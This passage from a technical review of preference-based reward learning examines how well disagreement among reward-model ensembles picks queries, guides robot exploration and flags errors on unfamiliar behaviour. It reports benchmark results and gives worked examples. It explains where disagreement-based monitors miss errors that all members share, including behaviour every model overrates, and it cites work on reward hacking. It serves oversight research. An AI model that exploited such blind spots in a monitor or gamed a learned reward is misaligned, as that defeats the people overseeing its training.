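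Rahtz and colleagues also tried the simpler labels from the original ReQueST (good, neutral and unsafe), but the agent then barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. Random actions miss rare events in a simulator just as they do in a real arena, even though an imaginary clip can in principle show anything.

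ReQueST did poorly in a separate test. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, showed an agent one demonstration of how to arrange some shapes, then let it ask whether other arrangements would also be acceptable. They compared ReQueST with their own method, GEM, using the same kind of reward model and the same demonstration for both. ReQueST failed to learn a reward that worked in new environments on any of eight tasks with a simulated user. On a ninth task, three people each answered 30 queries from both methods, and GEM again did far better.

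GEM also looks for disagreement, but between two reward functions that differ in a known way. It might propose that the distance between the circle and the square doesn't matter, and train a new reward function $R'$ on that assumption. It then shows the user the arrangement that maximises

$$R'(s)-c\,R(s),$$

where $R$ is the current reward function and $c$ is a constant. The user sees an arrangement that the new function scores highly and the old one doesn't, and the answer decides whether GEM keeps the proposal. Without the subtraction, GEM succeeded on only some of the tasks. Four networks with different random weights can disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the task, so with 30 labels to spend, two well-chosen hypotheses are likely to produce better questions. The price is that somebody has to know in advance what sort of hypotheses to compare.

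### Rewarding the robot for disagreement

Synthetic queries need a good simulator. Without one, the robot can go and find the uncertain behaviour itself. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an exploration bonus, a common device in reinforcement learning that pays an agent extra for trying unfamiliar things. Their method, RUNE, trains the robot on

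$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)+\beta_t\,u(s,a),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

where $\bar r$ is the members' average reward, $u$ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and $\beta_t$ is a weight that shrinks as training goes on. There are three members, and their rewards lie between −1 and 1. The weight starts at 0.05. With $\rho=0.0001$, one of the three decay rates Liang and colleagues tried, it halves about every 6,900 steps.

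The bonus is small, so it mostly affects choices between behaviours with similar average rewards. Suppose a robot is learning to open a door, and all three reward models give a familiar push a reward of 0.40. They give an untested pull 0.89, 0.39 and −0.11, which averages 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.5. At the initial weight of 0.05, the pull gets a bonus of 0.025, and its total of 0.415 beats the push. If the pull had averaged 0.37 with the same standard deviation, its total would have been 0.395 and the push would have won.

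After the robot pulls the door, its memory holds a clip of the pull. RUNE builds on PEBBLE, which here chose queries by disagreement, so the clip is a strong candidate for the next comparison. A human's answer brings the members closer together, and the bonus for pulling falls. Once the label budget runs out, this correction stops and the members may disagree about some behaviour indefinitely, which is a good reason to fade out the bonus on a schedule instead of waiting for the disagreement to vanish.

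Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. These are the final success rates at the smaller of two label budgets:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
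| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |

With the larger budgets and a seventh task included, RUNE scored higher in 12 of 14 comparisons and tied at 100% in the other two, but each figure averages only five runs. PEBBLE's 80% on Door Close has a standard deviation of 40 points, consistent with four complete successes and one complete failure, so RUNE's lead there may be due to a single run. Liang and colleagues also reported RUNE's best result across its decay rates, which gave it an advantage because plain PEBBLE has no bonus to tune.

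Some of the benefit comes from exploration in general. Three other bonuses, which reward unfamiliar states or unpredictable outcomes without using the reward models, also made PEBBLE learn faster. RUNE learned fastest on every task in that comparison, which suggests that reward disagreement has some benefit beyond that of novelty alone. On Door Open, RUNE's reward models also ended up closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's when tested on states from random behaviour. Using five or seven reward models instead of three made little difference.

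In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) reran RUNE while testing their own method and found a smaller, less consistent benefit. Across six Meta-World tasks, PEBBLE finished at an average success rate of 53% and RUNE at 60%. The bonus raised success on Window Open from 20% to 60% but lowered it on Door Lock from 82% to 54%. When they added the same bonus to another preference-learning algorithm, Meta-Reward-Net, the average rose from 54% to 70% and every task improved. The bonus probably helps on average, but it could easily lower success on a single task.

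### Planning a route to uncertain behaviour

RUNE pays the robot for uncertain behaviour only after the robot has tried it. UBP2, the method in *UBP2*, instead uses a learned model of the robot's dynamics to predict where uncertain behaviour lies and then heads for it. At every time step it imagines 512 action sequences, usually 7 steps long and sometimes 11, and refines the best of them over six rounds. It scores each sequence by

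$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\bar r_t+w_r u^r_t+w_d u^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\bar q_H+w_q u^q_H\big).$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\bar r_t$ is the average predicted reward at step $t$, and $\bar q_H$ is the average estimate of the total reward after the last step. The three $u$ terms measure the disagreement within each of three ensembles, which predict reward, the next state and long-run value. Training automatically adjusts the weight $w$ on each term. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Once it has used up its labels, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

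On ten Meta-World tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged over all of training, a measure that rewards fast learning, was 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. A version of UBP2 that planned ahead but ignored all disagreement scored 62.6%, so planning alone explains very little of UBP2's lead over RUNE.

Reward disagreement explains little of it either. This table shows the average success rate with different terms in the planning score:

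| Disagreement included in the score | Success |
|---|---|
| Reward, next state and value | 76.1% |
| Next state and value | 75.5% |
| Reward and next state | 74.3% |
| Reward and value | 69.8% |
| Value only | 72.5% |
| Next state only | 70.8% |
| Reward only | 67.7% |

Removing reward disagreement from the full score lowers the result by 0.6 points, while removing disagreement about the next state lowers it by 6.3. Adding reward disagreement to value disagreement lowers the result from 72.5% to 69.8%. With five runs per task, differences of two or three points may be noise, but there is no sign here that reward disagreement was the main reason to explore.

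Reward disagreement still has some influence in the second row, however. Each member of the value ensemble learns from the rewards predicted by one particular reward model, so when the reward models disagree, the value estimates tend to disagree too. UBP2's rule for choosing comparisons also relies partly on reward disagreement, and removing that rule lowered the average to 69.3%. Choosing what to ask about therefore seems to have mattered more than the reward bonus for reaching behaviour worth asking about.

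In a further experiment, the planner subtracted the disagreement terms at test time instead of adding them, so that a trained robot would keep to behaviour its models agreed about. The robot did worse on all four tasks. Its success rate fell from 77.7% to 30.8% on Drawer Open, for example, and from 86.2% to 51.0% on Coffee Button. The researchers suspect that disagreement is useful for exploring but isn't a reliable measure of risk. The penalty covered all three ensembles, so the reward models may not have caused the drop.

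### Informative clips can be hard to judge

In ReQueST's digit experiment, the simulated user was a program that compared each synthetic image with real labelled digits. It always produced a label, even for a smudge that a person might not be able to label.

Reddy and colleagues varied the realism weight $\lambda$ to see how far queries should depart from ordinary behaviour. An intermediate value worked best for the digit task. The navigation task needed $\lambda=0$, because no realistic trajectory reached the trap. In Car Racing, the most realistic setting worked best, with every frame following the simulator's predictions. Less constrained clips had higher acquisition scores but looked wrong. At first the optimiser produced incomprehensible clips even with a large $\lambda$, and starting from a real recorded state helped to fix this. Strange queries are therefore worth asking when the agent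 will later face strange situations, and otherwise realism is the better choice.

Rahtz and colleagues' contractors had to label clips from a faulty simulator. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and in long clips the whole scene could become a jumble of colours. The contractors' instructions were to draw a zero whenever they couldn't tell what was happening. Zero was also the correct answer when no apple was in sight, so the reward model couldn't distinguish clips without apples from clips the contractors couldn't interpret. Performance stopped improving after roughly 250 labelled clips, and Rahtz and colleagues mostly blamed the simulator for the reward model's remaining mistakes.

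Real clips are sharp, but they can still make bad questions. Ni and colleagues note that a clip in which the robot arm barely moves may score high on uncertainty, yet it reveals little about the task and is easy to mislabel. Their method chooses pairs with plenty of motion in clearly different directions. Unlike RUNE's, its exploration bonus rewards positions that are common in the labelled comparisons but rare in the robot's recent experience. Added to PEBBLE, the full method reached an average success rate of 86%, compared with 60% for RUNE. It changes both the exploration and the questions, so the gap doesn't show which change matters more. A scripted teacher gave the labels, so easier questions couldn't have reduced human error.

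Another option is to explore only a little beyond what the robot does now. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 method, Proximal Policy Exploration, that encourages the robot to visit rarely sampled behaviour close to its current policy and balances familiar and unfamiliar clips in its queries. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) starts from a new state and compares the trajectory of the latest learned controller with that of an alternative, such as an earlier version. Both trajectories then come from working controllers, which should make them easier to judge than arbitrary trajectories generated by an optimiser.

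Changing the robot's surroundings instead of its behaviour can also make a comparison more informative. On a dry floor, no comparison will show whether people mind the robot splashing through puddles. *CRED* (2026) designs the environment along with the pair of trajectories, because how much an answer reveals depends on both. An ordinary walk through a puddle might be as informative as a bizarre gait, and much easier to judge.

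Exploration also carries a physical risk. RUNE and UBP2 ran in simulators, where a bad action does no physical damage, but a bonus for disagreement could send a real robot towards behaviour that nobody has yet judged. Learned simulators reduce this risk. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, found that training with a learned simulator also let them synthesise varied queries safely, and that learning then took far fewer real interactions.

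But a simulator needs data, and the random actions that ReQueST first used to collect it can be dangerous. Rahtz and colleagues repeated their experiment after deleting every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, and the finished agent was about as safe as before. It could learn to stay away from the edge because the remaining recordings included approaches to it. They warn that this won't work when nothing visible separates safe from unsafe, as when a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor only has to open its grip to break it.

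## How closely does disagreement follow the reward model's true error?

Methods that use disagreement to choose comparisons or guide exploration assume that reward models differ most where they are most wrong. Some state this assumption explicitly. Liang and colleagues took high variance as a sign that the teacher had given few preferences about a state or action. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which uses an ensemble of long-run value estimates instead of reward models, assumes that some function of the uncertainty bounds the error in the reward.

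The assumption is easy to test where the right answer is known, by measuring the ensemble's error and disagreement on each case and checking whether the two rise together.

### What counts as an error?

In a simulator, a program can compute the true reward for any clip, and that reward determines the right answer. Written replies have no such formula, so researchers use an oracle, a model that stands in for the human. If the oracle also labels the training data, its judgments count as the truth in that experiment.

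The error itself can mean three things. Suppose the human would prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with a probability of 60%:

- **Error in preference probability:** an ensemble that predicts 95% is 35 points off, and one that predicts 45% is 15 points off.
- **Error in ranking:** the ensemble at 95% picks the right clip and the one at 45% picks the wrong one, even though its probability is closer to the truth.
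- **Error in reward:** the ensemble's score for a single clip differs from the clip's true reward.

Reward error is the hardest to measure, because each reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) had ten identically trained language reward models score the better of two replies, and reports that the median variance in their scores was 3.81 to 5.14, depending on the dataset. They also disagreed about the difference between the two replies' scores, which the constants don't affect, but they disagreed much less on reasoning questions.

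The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank $n$ cases by disagreement, rank them again by error, and write $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of case $i$. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 if the orders match, 0 on average if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. For example, if five pairs of clips rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by disagreement and 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 by error, the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is 0.3. Ranks ignore scale, which is convenient because the size of the disagreement partly depends on arbitrary training choices.

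*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that if the stand-in for the truth used to measure error is off by $\eta$ on some case, every ensemble member's measured error shifts by $\eta$, while the disagreement doesn't change. This noise can't be told apart from a mistake that all the members share, so it tends to make disagreement look like a worse guide to true error than it is.

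### Good calibration doesn't locate the mistakes

Papers on reward models often report calibration instead. A model is well calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives its favourite an 80% chance, the favourite wins 80% of the time. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

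where $n_b$ of the $n$ cases fall into bin $b$.

Suppose a reward model compares 1,000 pairs of ordinary strides and 1,000 pairs that include a belly slide, and always assigns an 80% probability to the option it scores higher. It is right on 95% of the stride pairs and 65% of the slide pairs, which is 80% overall, so its calibration error is zero. Yet 350 of its 400 mistakes involve slides, and a reviewer couldn't use the predicted probabilities to find them because they are the same for every pair.

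Even very poorly calibrated confidence can perfectly separate a model's correct predictions from its mistakes. For example, a model might be 99% confident whenever it is right and 90% confident whenever it is wrong. *RewardUQ* therefore scores confident false predictions separately from calibration.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, draw the same distinction for reward intervals. An interval method has 90% marginal coverage if its intervals contain the true reward in 90% of all cases. If a tenth of the clips show falls, a method can reach 90% by covering all the clips without falls and none of the clips with them. Conditional coverage requires the intervals to contain the true reward in 90% of cases for each kind of input. Pan and colleagues prove that their method approaches conditional coverage as data accumulate, but the proof assumes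 that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data, which is no longer true whenever a robot in training learns something new.

### Gleave and Irving's test on summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022) measured the correlation between disagreement and true error for reward models that judge summaries. Their networks were tiny by today's standards, so the numbers are of historical interest, but the method is still a good template.

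Gleave and Irving trained their reward models on 92,858 human comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. They tested them on another 50,719 of these comparisons, and on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries as an out-of-distribution test. Every member of an ensemble started as a copy of one pretrained language model, with 117 million, 417 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They replaced each copy's last layer with a random one that outputs a reward, then fine-tuned the whole network. For each member, they gave every training comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each member learned from about half of the data.

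They first tried to save labels. At each step, a program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human's answer to one of them, up to 4,096 answers in total. It chose in one of four ways:

- at random
- by the entropy of the prediction
- by the variance of the members' probabilities
- by Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and takes the candidate to which that member gives the highest reward

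None of the last three did significantly better than random selection over five runs, and the same was true on the news summaries and with a budget of 1,024 labels.

Three things could have gone wrong. The members' disagreement might be a poor guide to their errors, the rules might have made poor use of a good guide, or all the comparisons might have been about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving set up an experiment with a known truth:

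1. Train one model on the full set of human comparisons and treat it as the oracle.
2. Draw new labels at random according to the oracle's probabilities, and train an ensemble on a subset of the comparisons with these labels.
3. For each test comparison, measure the error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's predicted probabilities and the oracle's.
4. Compute the variance of the members' probabilities, and correlate its ranks with those of the error.

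Because the oracle supplies exact probabilities, close calls aren't counted as mistakes in this test. If the ensemble and the oracle both give 55%, the ensemble's error is zero.

The correlation between disagreement and true error was about 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. Larger networks did slightly better. Resampling the data for each member seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant. The predicted probabilities were fairly well calibrated against human labels, so the models' confidence was roughly right on average, but their disagreement was only a weak guide to where they were wrong.

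The peak of 0.36 came on the news summaries, but it is limited evidence for novelty detection because those summaries weren't much of a challenge. When trained on all the human data, the largest model agreed with people on 65.9% of the news comparisons and 64.8% of the Reddit ones. Switching to a different kind of document is a much milder change than a robot switching from walking to sliding.

### What a correlation of 0.36 finds

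For a reviewer who checks the 100 most-disputed of 1,000 cases, the table shows roughly how many of the 100 worst errors they would find, and how many would lie in the half of the cases with the least disagreement. The figures assume that disagreement and error, suitably rescaled, follow a joint bell curve.

| Rank correlation | Worst errors among the 100 most-disputed cases | Worst errors among the 500 least-disputed cases |
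|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.36 | 25 | 24 |
| 0.7 | 48 | 5 |

At a correlation of 0.36, the reviewer finds two and a half times as many of the worst errors as random checking would, but misses three quarters of them. Finding half would take about 260 checks. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding a few bad cases to label, but it is far too weak a signal to justify trusting every case below a disagreement threshold, because about a quarter of the worst errors come with less disagreement than the typical case.

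### Why was the correlation so low?

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too alike. All of them started from one pretrained model and stayed close to it, so they probably inherited many of the same mistakes. Staying close to the pretrained model lets fine-tuning work with fewer labels, but it also reduces the diversity that an ensemble needs. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several separate language models. Eisenstein and colleagues later tested this explanation and found that shared pretraining does limit the diversity of reward models.

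They doubted that the selection rule was to blame, because choosing by variance had worked for Christiano and colleagues. This argument is fairly weak, given how mixed the 2017 results were.

Gleave and Irving acknowledged that the study covered only one task, on which random selection may be hard to beat. They also noted that the program could choose only from existing pairs, while newly written summaries might have made more informative comparisons. They speculated from the upward trend that thousands of members might be enough.

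Even in an ideal ensemble, disagreement can't correlate perfectly with the size of the error, because it can at best indicate how large an error is likely to be, and a very uncertain prediction can still turn out right by luck. Suppose errors follow a bell curve whose width varies from case to case but is within a factor of 1.5 of the median in about two thirds of cases. Even the exact widths would then have a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with the sizes of the errors. An ensemble of three models gives only a rough estimate of each width, which lowers the correlation to a little over 0.2.

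Those values are close to the measured ones. A correlation of 0.36 is therefore weak evidence that the members were too alike, although Eisenstein and colleagues' result independently supports that explanation. If this simple account is roughly right, an ensemble of thousands would hardly have done better than one of 42. Lucky guesses and hidden mistakes both make disagreement a worse guide for the reviewer.

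### More recent language reward models

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (October 2026) made a similar measurement in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* They had a language model relabel UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and replies, and trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts. A preference model reads two replies together and outputs the probability that the first is better. They then compared the five models' average prediction with the language model's choice on 37,614 comparisons from prompts that none of the five had seen.

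The ensemble made more errors on comparisons where its members disagreed more. It picked the same reply as the oracle 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance. Accuracy fell steadily from there to 59.4% in the tenth with the highest variance, compared with 75.7% overall.

Four years on, disagreement still looks like a modest guide to a reward model's mistakes. A reviewer who checked only the most-disputed tenth of predictions would find about 17% of all the mistakes, compared with 10% for random checking. Even a perfect detector would find only 41%, because there are more mistakes than predictions in that tenth. Formenti and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.670, which means that a randomly chosen mistake has a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This corresponds to a rank correlation of about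 0.25, where a perfect detector of yes-or-no mistakes would score 0.74.

Some of this fall in accuracy may come from pairs of replies that are nearly tied. A language model asked twice to compare two similar replies can give different answers, so even a perfect ensemble would sometimes fail to match the oracle's label. Close pairs also tend to have high variance, as Mu and colleagues argued for robot clips. Disagreement within the ensemble could therefore coincide with mismatches on near-ties that no amount of training would prevent.

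Formenti and colleagues' second experiment gives more reason for caution. They trained two language models as opponents. The first answers a prompt in a way meant to keep the ensemble's disagreement low, and the second reads that answer and writes an alternative meant to maximise disagreement. The ensemble's average variance on their replies rose from 0.0051 before training to 0.0139 afterwards. Yet its error rate fell from 34.3% on the untrained models' replies to 19.4% on the trained models', according to an oracle that judged each pair 11 times.

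Among the trained models' replies, high variance was still associated with more errors. Pairs above a fixed threshold had an error rate of 29.7% and contained about half of all the mistakes. Among the untrained models' replies, however, pairs above the same threshold had an error rate of roughly 44%. Disagreement was therefore somewhat useful for ranking replies from one source by risk of error, but the same level of disagreement corresponded to a different error rate when the source changed. This is a serious problem for using disagreement as an alarm, because the agent being monitored keeps changing.

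Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, found a similar relationship with a single preference model that estimates its uncertainty from how far a new pair is from its training data. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose on two standard benchmarks, with p-values below $10^{-29}$ and $10^{-136}$. Values this small rule out coincidence, but with thousands of pairs even a weak correlation can produce them. In a more practical test, sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger and more expensive language model improved accuracy more than sending the same number at random.

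### Simulated control, where the truth is free

The same test should be much easier with simulated robots, because the true reward is available at every time step. Still, no study seems to have published a rank correlation between reward-model disagreement and reward error in simulated control, although several come close.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) reports how well learned rewards correlate with the true reward on six simulated robots, with different amounts of noise in the feedback. These correlations show how accurate the reward models are overall, but not whether the models disagree more where their errors are larger.

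Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared the calibration of five ways of estimating uncertainty, including a five-member ensemble, on recordings of a walking robot. Their method, which tracks a distribution over a small subspace of one network's weights, had the lowest expected calibration error. The ensemble, trained on actively chosen comparisons, had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Both scores are averages over all the test comparisons, so they can hide poor estimates on some of them, as in the example of the strides and slides.

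In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for reward errors by freezing a finished reward model and using it to train a new agent from scratch. In a small grid world with two rooms, agents rarely visited one of the rooms during reward learning, and single networks sometimes gave that room falsely high rewards. Some of the new agents went there and earned almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original agent. Averaging shrinks only the errors that the networks don't share, so these five must have disagreed about at least some of the false rewards, which is indirect evidence that disagreement can follow error in simple environments.

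The choice of test cases would matter, as McKinney and colleagues' experiment with a simulated running robot shows. The more the original agent practised during reward learning, the better it ran, but the worse new agents did when they trained on the finished reward model. The researchers suspect that, with more practice, most of the labels covered good running, so the reward model had little guidance about a beginner's clumsy movements. A test that used only the skilled agent's strides could show small errors and little disagreement, and miss the errors that misled the new agents.

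The missing measurement would need no extra labels. A researcher could take any ensemble trained with a scripted teacher, put its members' scores and the true reward on a common scale, and correlate disagreement with error across states. It would be best to report separate correlations for an inexperienced agent's movements and a trained agent's, since a pooled correlation could hide a poor match on either.

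## Does disagreement rise on unfamiliar behaviour?

Disagreement among reward models rises, on average, as a policy moves away from the behaviour in the labelled comparisons. But some new behaviour is bad and still gets a high score from every reward model, so disagreement can't reveal it. How useful disagreement is as a warning therefore depends on how much bad behaviour it misses and how much harmless behaviour it flags.

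### How a novelty flag works

The design is much the same for a walking robot as for a chatbot:

1. Set aside some familiar behaviour, similar to the labelled segments, that no member has trained on.
2. Put the members' scores on a common scale and calculate their standard deviation for each of these segments.
3. Choose a threshold that nearly all of the values fall below, such as the 95th percentile.
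4. Score the agent's new behaviour in the same way, and send every segment above the threshold to a human.

Many systems rely on the idea that models in an ensemble disagree more on unfamiliar behaviour. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation across reward models to detect unfamiliar replies from language models. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) applies the idea to an ensemble of policies, whose planned movements should nearly match in familiar situations and vary widely in unfamiliar ones.

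A flag's detection rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good cases it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Formenti and colleagues reported the AUROC, which can be used to compare detectors without picking a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so a useless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

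A flag with respectable rates can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a robot produces 10,000 segments and the ensemble misjudges 1% of them. A flag with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 60 of the 100 misjudged segments, and also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 60 of the 555 flags are correct, or about 11%. The proportion depends heavily on how common the mistakes are:

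| Share of segments misjudged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |

For a human with limited time, 11% is a good result. Checking 555 segments at random would find only five or six mistakes, so the flag makes the search about 11 times as productive. At four seconds per segment, checking 555 segments would take 37 minutes, compared with 11 hours for all 10,000.

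The same flag is a poor guarantee of safety. It leaves 40 misjudged segments among the 9,445 that nobody checks, and if their scores are too high, further training will make that behaviour more common. A robot also couldn't simply stop at every flag, because with a 5% false-alarm rate, an episode of 50 harmless segments has a 92% chance of at least one alarm, assuming the alarms are independent.

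### New behaviour isn't always misjudged

The arithmetic treated misjudged segments as the ones to catch, but disagreement is usually described as a sign of novelty. The two overlap only partly. In this invented example, three members score five movements, and the flag goes up when the standard deviation exceeds 0.5:

| Movement | Members' scores | Average | Standard deviation | True reward | Flag? |
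|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride (familiar, judged correctly) | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | No |
| Belly slide (novel, misjudged) | 2.0, 0.2, 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.92 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Forward dive (novel, misjudged) | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.10 | −1.0 | No |
| Hop (novel, judged correctly) | 1.4, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Limp (familiar, misjudged) | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.2 | No |

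Disagreement reveals misjudged novel behaviour only when the reward models misjudge it in different ways. The three models misjudge the slide differently, but they all overrate the dive by about the same amount. Overrating the dive is also the more dangerous error, because the dive's average score is higher and training on that average will favour it.

The hop is a false alarm for anyone looking for reward errors, since the members' average score is exactly right. The same thing happened on a larger scale in Formenti and colleagues' experiment with two language models trained as opponents, where disagreement nearly tripled while the error rate fell. Labelling the hop would still be useful, because it would bring the members' scores closer together and prevent later false alarms about hopping.

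The limp is familiar behaviour, but every member of the ensemble misjudges it. Perhaps the clips were too short to show the limp, so the raters treated it as a normal stride and the members learned to do the same. Disagreement can reveal mistakes on familiar behaviour if the labels are sparse or contradictory, but not if they are consistently wrong.

### The original case for ensembles

The idea that an ensemble of neural networks can detect unfamiliar inputs owes much to Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell's *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They trained networks from different random starting weights to recognise handwritten digits, then tested them on letters. The networks could only answer with a digit, so every answer had to be wrong. A good ensemble should therefore spread its probability over many digits.

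Averaging more networks made the prediction much less certain on letters, while it stayed confident on digits. The same happened when networks trained on photographs of house numbers were tested on animals and vehicles, and when networks trained only on dogs were tested on other images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed using a prediction only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise relying on a human or a simpler model. A competing method that randomly switches off parts of a single network made more confident mistakes.

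These experiments mostly measured the entropy of the averaged prediction, not disagreement. In a separate check of disagreement, the networks disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit and agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1. As with the dive, a new input resembled something familiar and got the same wrong answer from every network.

Another of their experiments is less encouraging for reward models. They fitted networks to 20 noisy points on a cubic curve and estimated the uncertainty between and beyond the points. The spread of five ordinary networks' predictions gave worse estimates than an ensemble in which each network also learned to predict its own variance. Disagreement among reward models is usually measured the first way, by the spread of predictions alone.

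### What happens as inputs get stranger

A robot's behaviour usually changes gradually, so it matters whether uncertainty rises with the change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this for several methods, including ensembles of ten networks. They rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also tested the methods on news articles about unfamiliar topics and on advertising data with some entries replaced at random.

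Ensembles did best on most measures, and their advantage often grew as the distortion increased. On the news articles, only ensembles were consistently less certain about unfamiliar topics than familiar ones. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

Even so, every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the inputs moved further from the training data. Good calibration on familiar inputs usually didn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. When Ovadia and colleagues repeated the test of showing letters to networks trained on digits, most methods gave confident answers. For reward models, these results undermine step 3 of the flag, which sets the threshold on familiar behaviour.

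These tests were also fairly easy, because the distorted pictures were not chosen for the ensemble's confidence in them, whereas reinforcement learning selects behaviour for its high scores.

### Tests on simulated and recorded robots

Researchers can use simulations to test a flag on faults that begin at a known moment. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights by a trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They then introduced nine kinds of fault partway through a flight, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine, with 20 flights for each kind. One detector measured disagreement among an ensemble of models, but these predicted the craft's next state rather than a reward, so the results apply only loosely to reward models.

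Disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.720, the fourth best of the eight. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the moments after a fault began also flagged 64% of normal moments. This false alarm rate ranged from 6% for one fault to 94% for another, where disagreement did no better than chance. With a threshold set on normal flights, the first alarm came an average of 132 steps after the fault, out of at most 334.

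An AUROC of 0.72 is much lower than that of the flag in the illustration, which would be 0.91 if disagreement follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad cases. Under the same assumption, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of good cases would catch only about 21% of bad cases at an AUROC of 0.72. Among the 10,000 segments, about 21 of the 516 flags would be correct.

The best detector, with an AUROC of 0.874, also used an ensemble, but it compared the predicted next state with the one that followed. Reward models can't do the same, because the true reward doesn't appear a moment later and someone has to ask a human for it. A detector that ranks cases well can also still be useless at the chosen threshold. This one was very slow, taking 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal data.

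Mittag and colleagues also found that disagreement tended to rise as a flight went on, even in flights without a fault. In these flights, a late moment scored higher than an early one about two thirds of the time. They corrected for this by comparing each faulty moment with a normal one at the same time step. Designers of a reward-model flag should check for a similar drift, or the flag may mostly detect that an episode is nearly over.

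Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, used recordings of a four-legged robot to test disagreement among five models that predicted its movement rather than its reward. In forecasts 100 steps long, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error, compared with the 0.36 that Gleave and Irving found for language reward models. Forecast errors accumulate step by step, which probably makes them easier to rank than reward errors.

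However, the disagreement was far too small. The true value should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time, but it did so only 4.6% of the time. Singh then multiplied the spread by correction factors fitted to nine recordings and tested them on a tenth recording. This corrected the figure for one standard deviation but not for two, so large errors were still more common than the spread implied. All the recordings showed the same gait, and nobody would know in advance the right correction for unfamiliar movements.

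### When a policy trains on the reward

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most thorough test with reward models. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained five base language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each base model into a reward model five times per task, with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were to summarise Reddit posts, to reply helpfully in a chat, and to summarise news articles without factual errors.

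On held-out examples like those in training, all 25 did about equally well. The largest models predicted the human's choice between two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across the 25. For chat replies, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points. A developer who looked only at these figures would have no reason to prefer one model over another. (Equal accuracy doesn't mean that they made the same mistakes, of course.)

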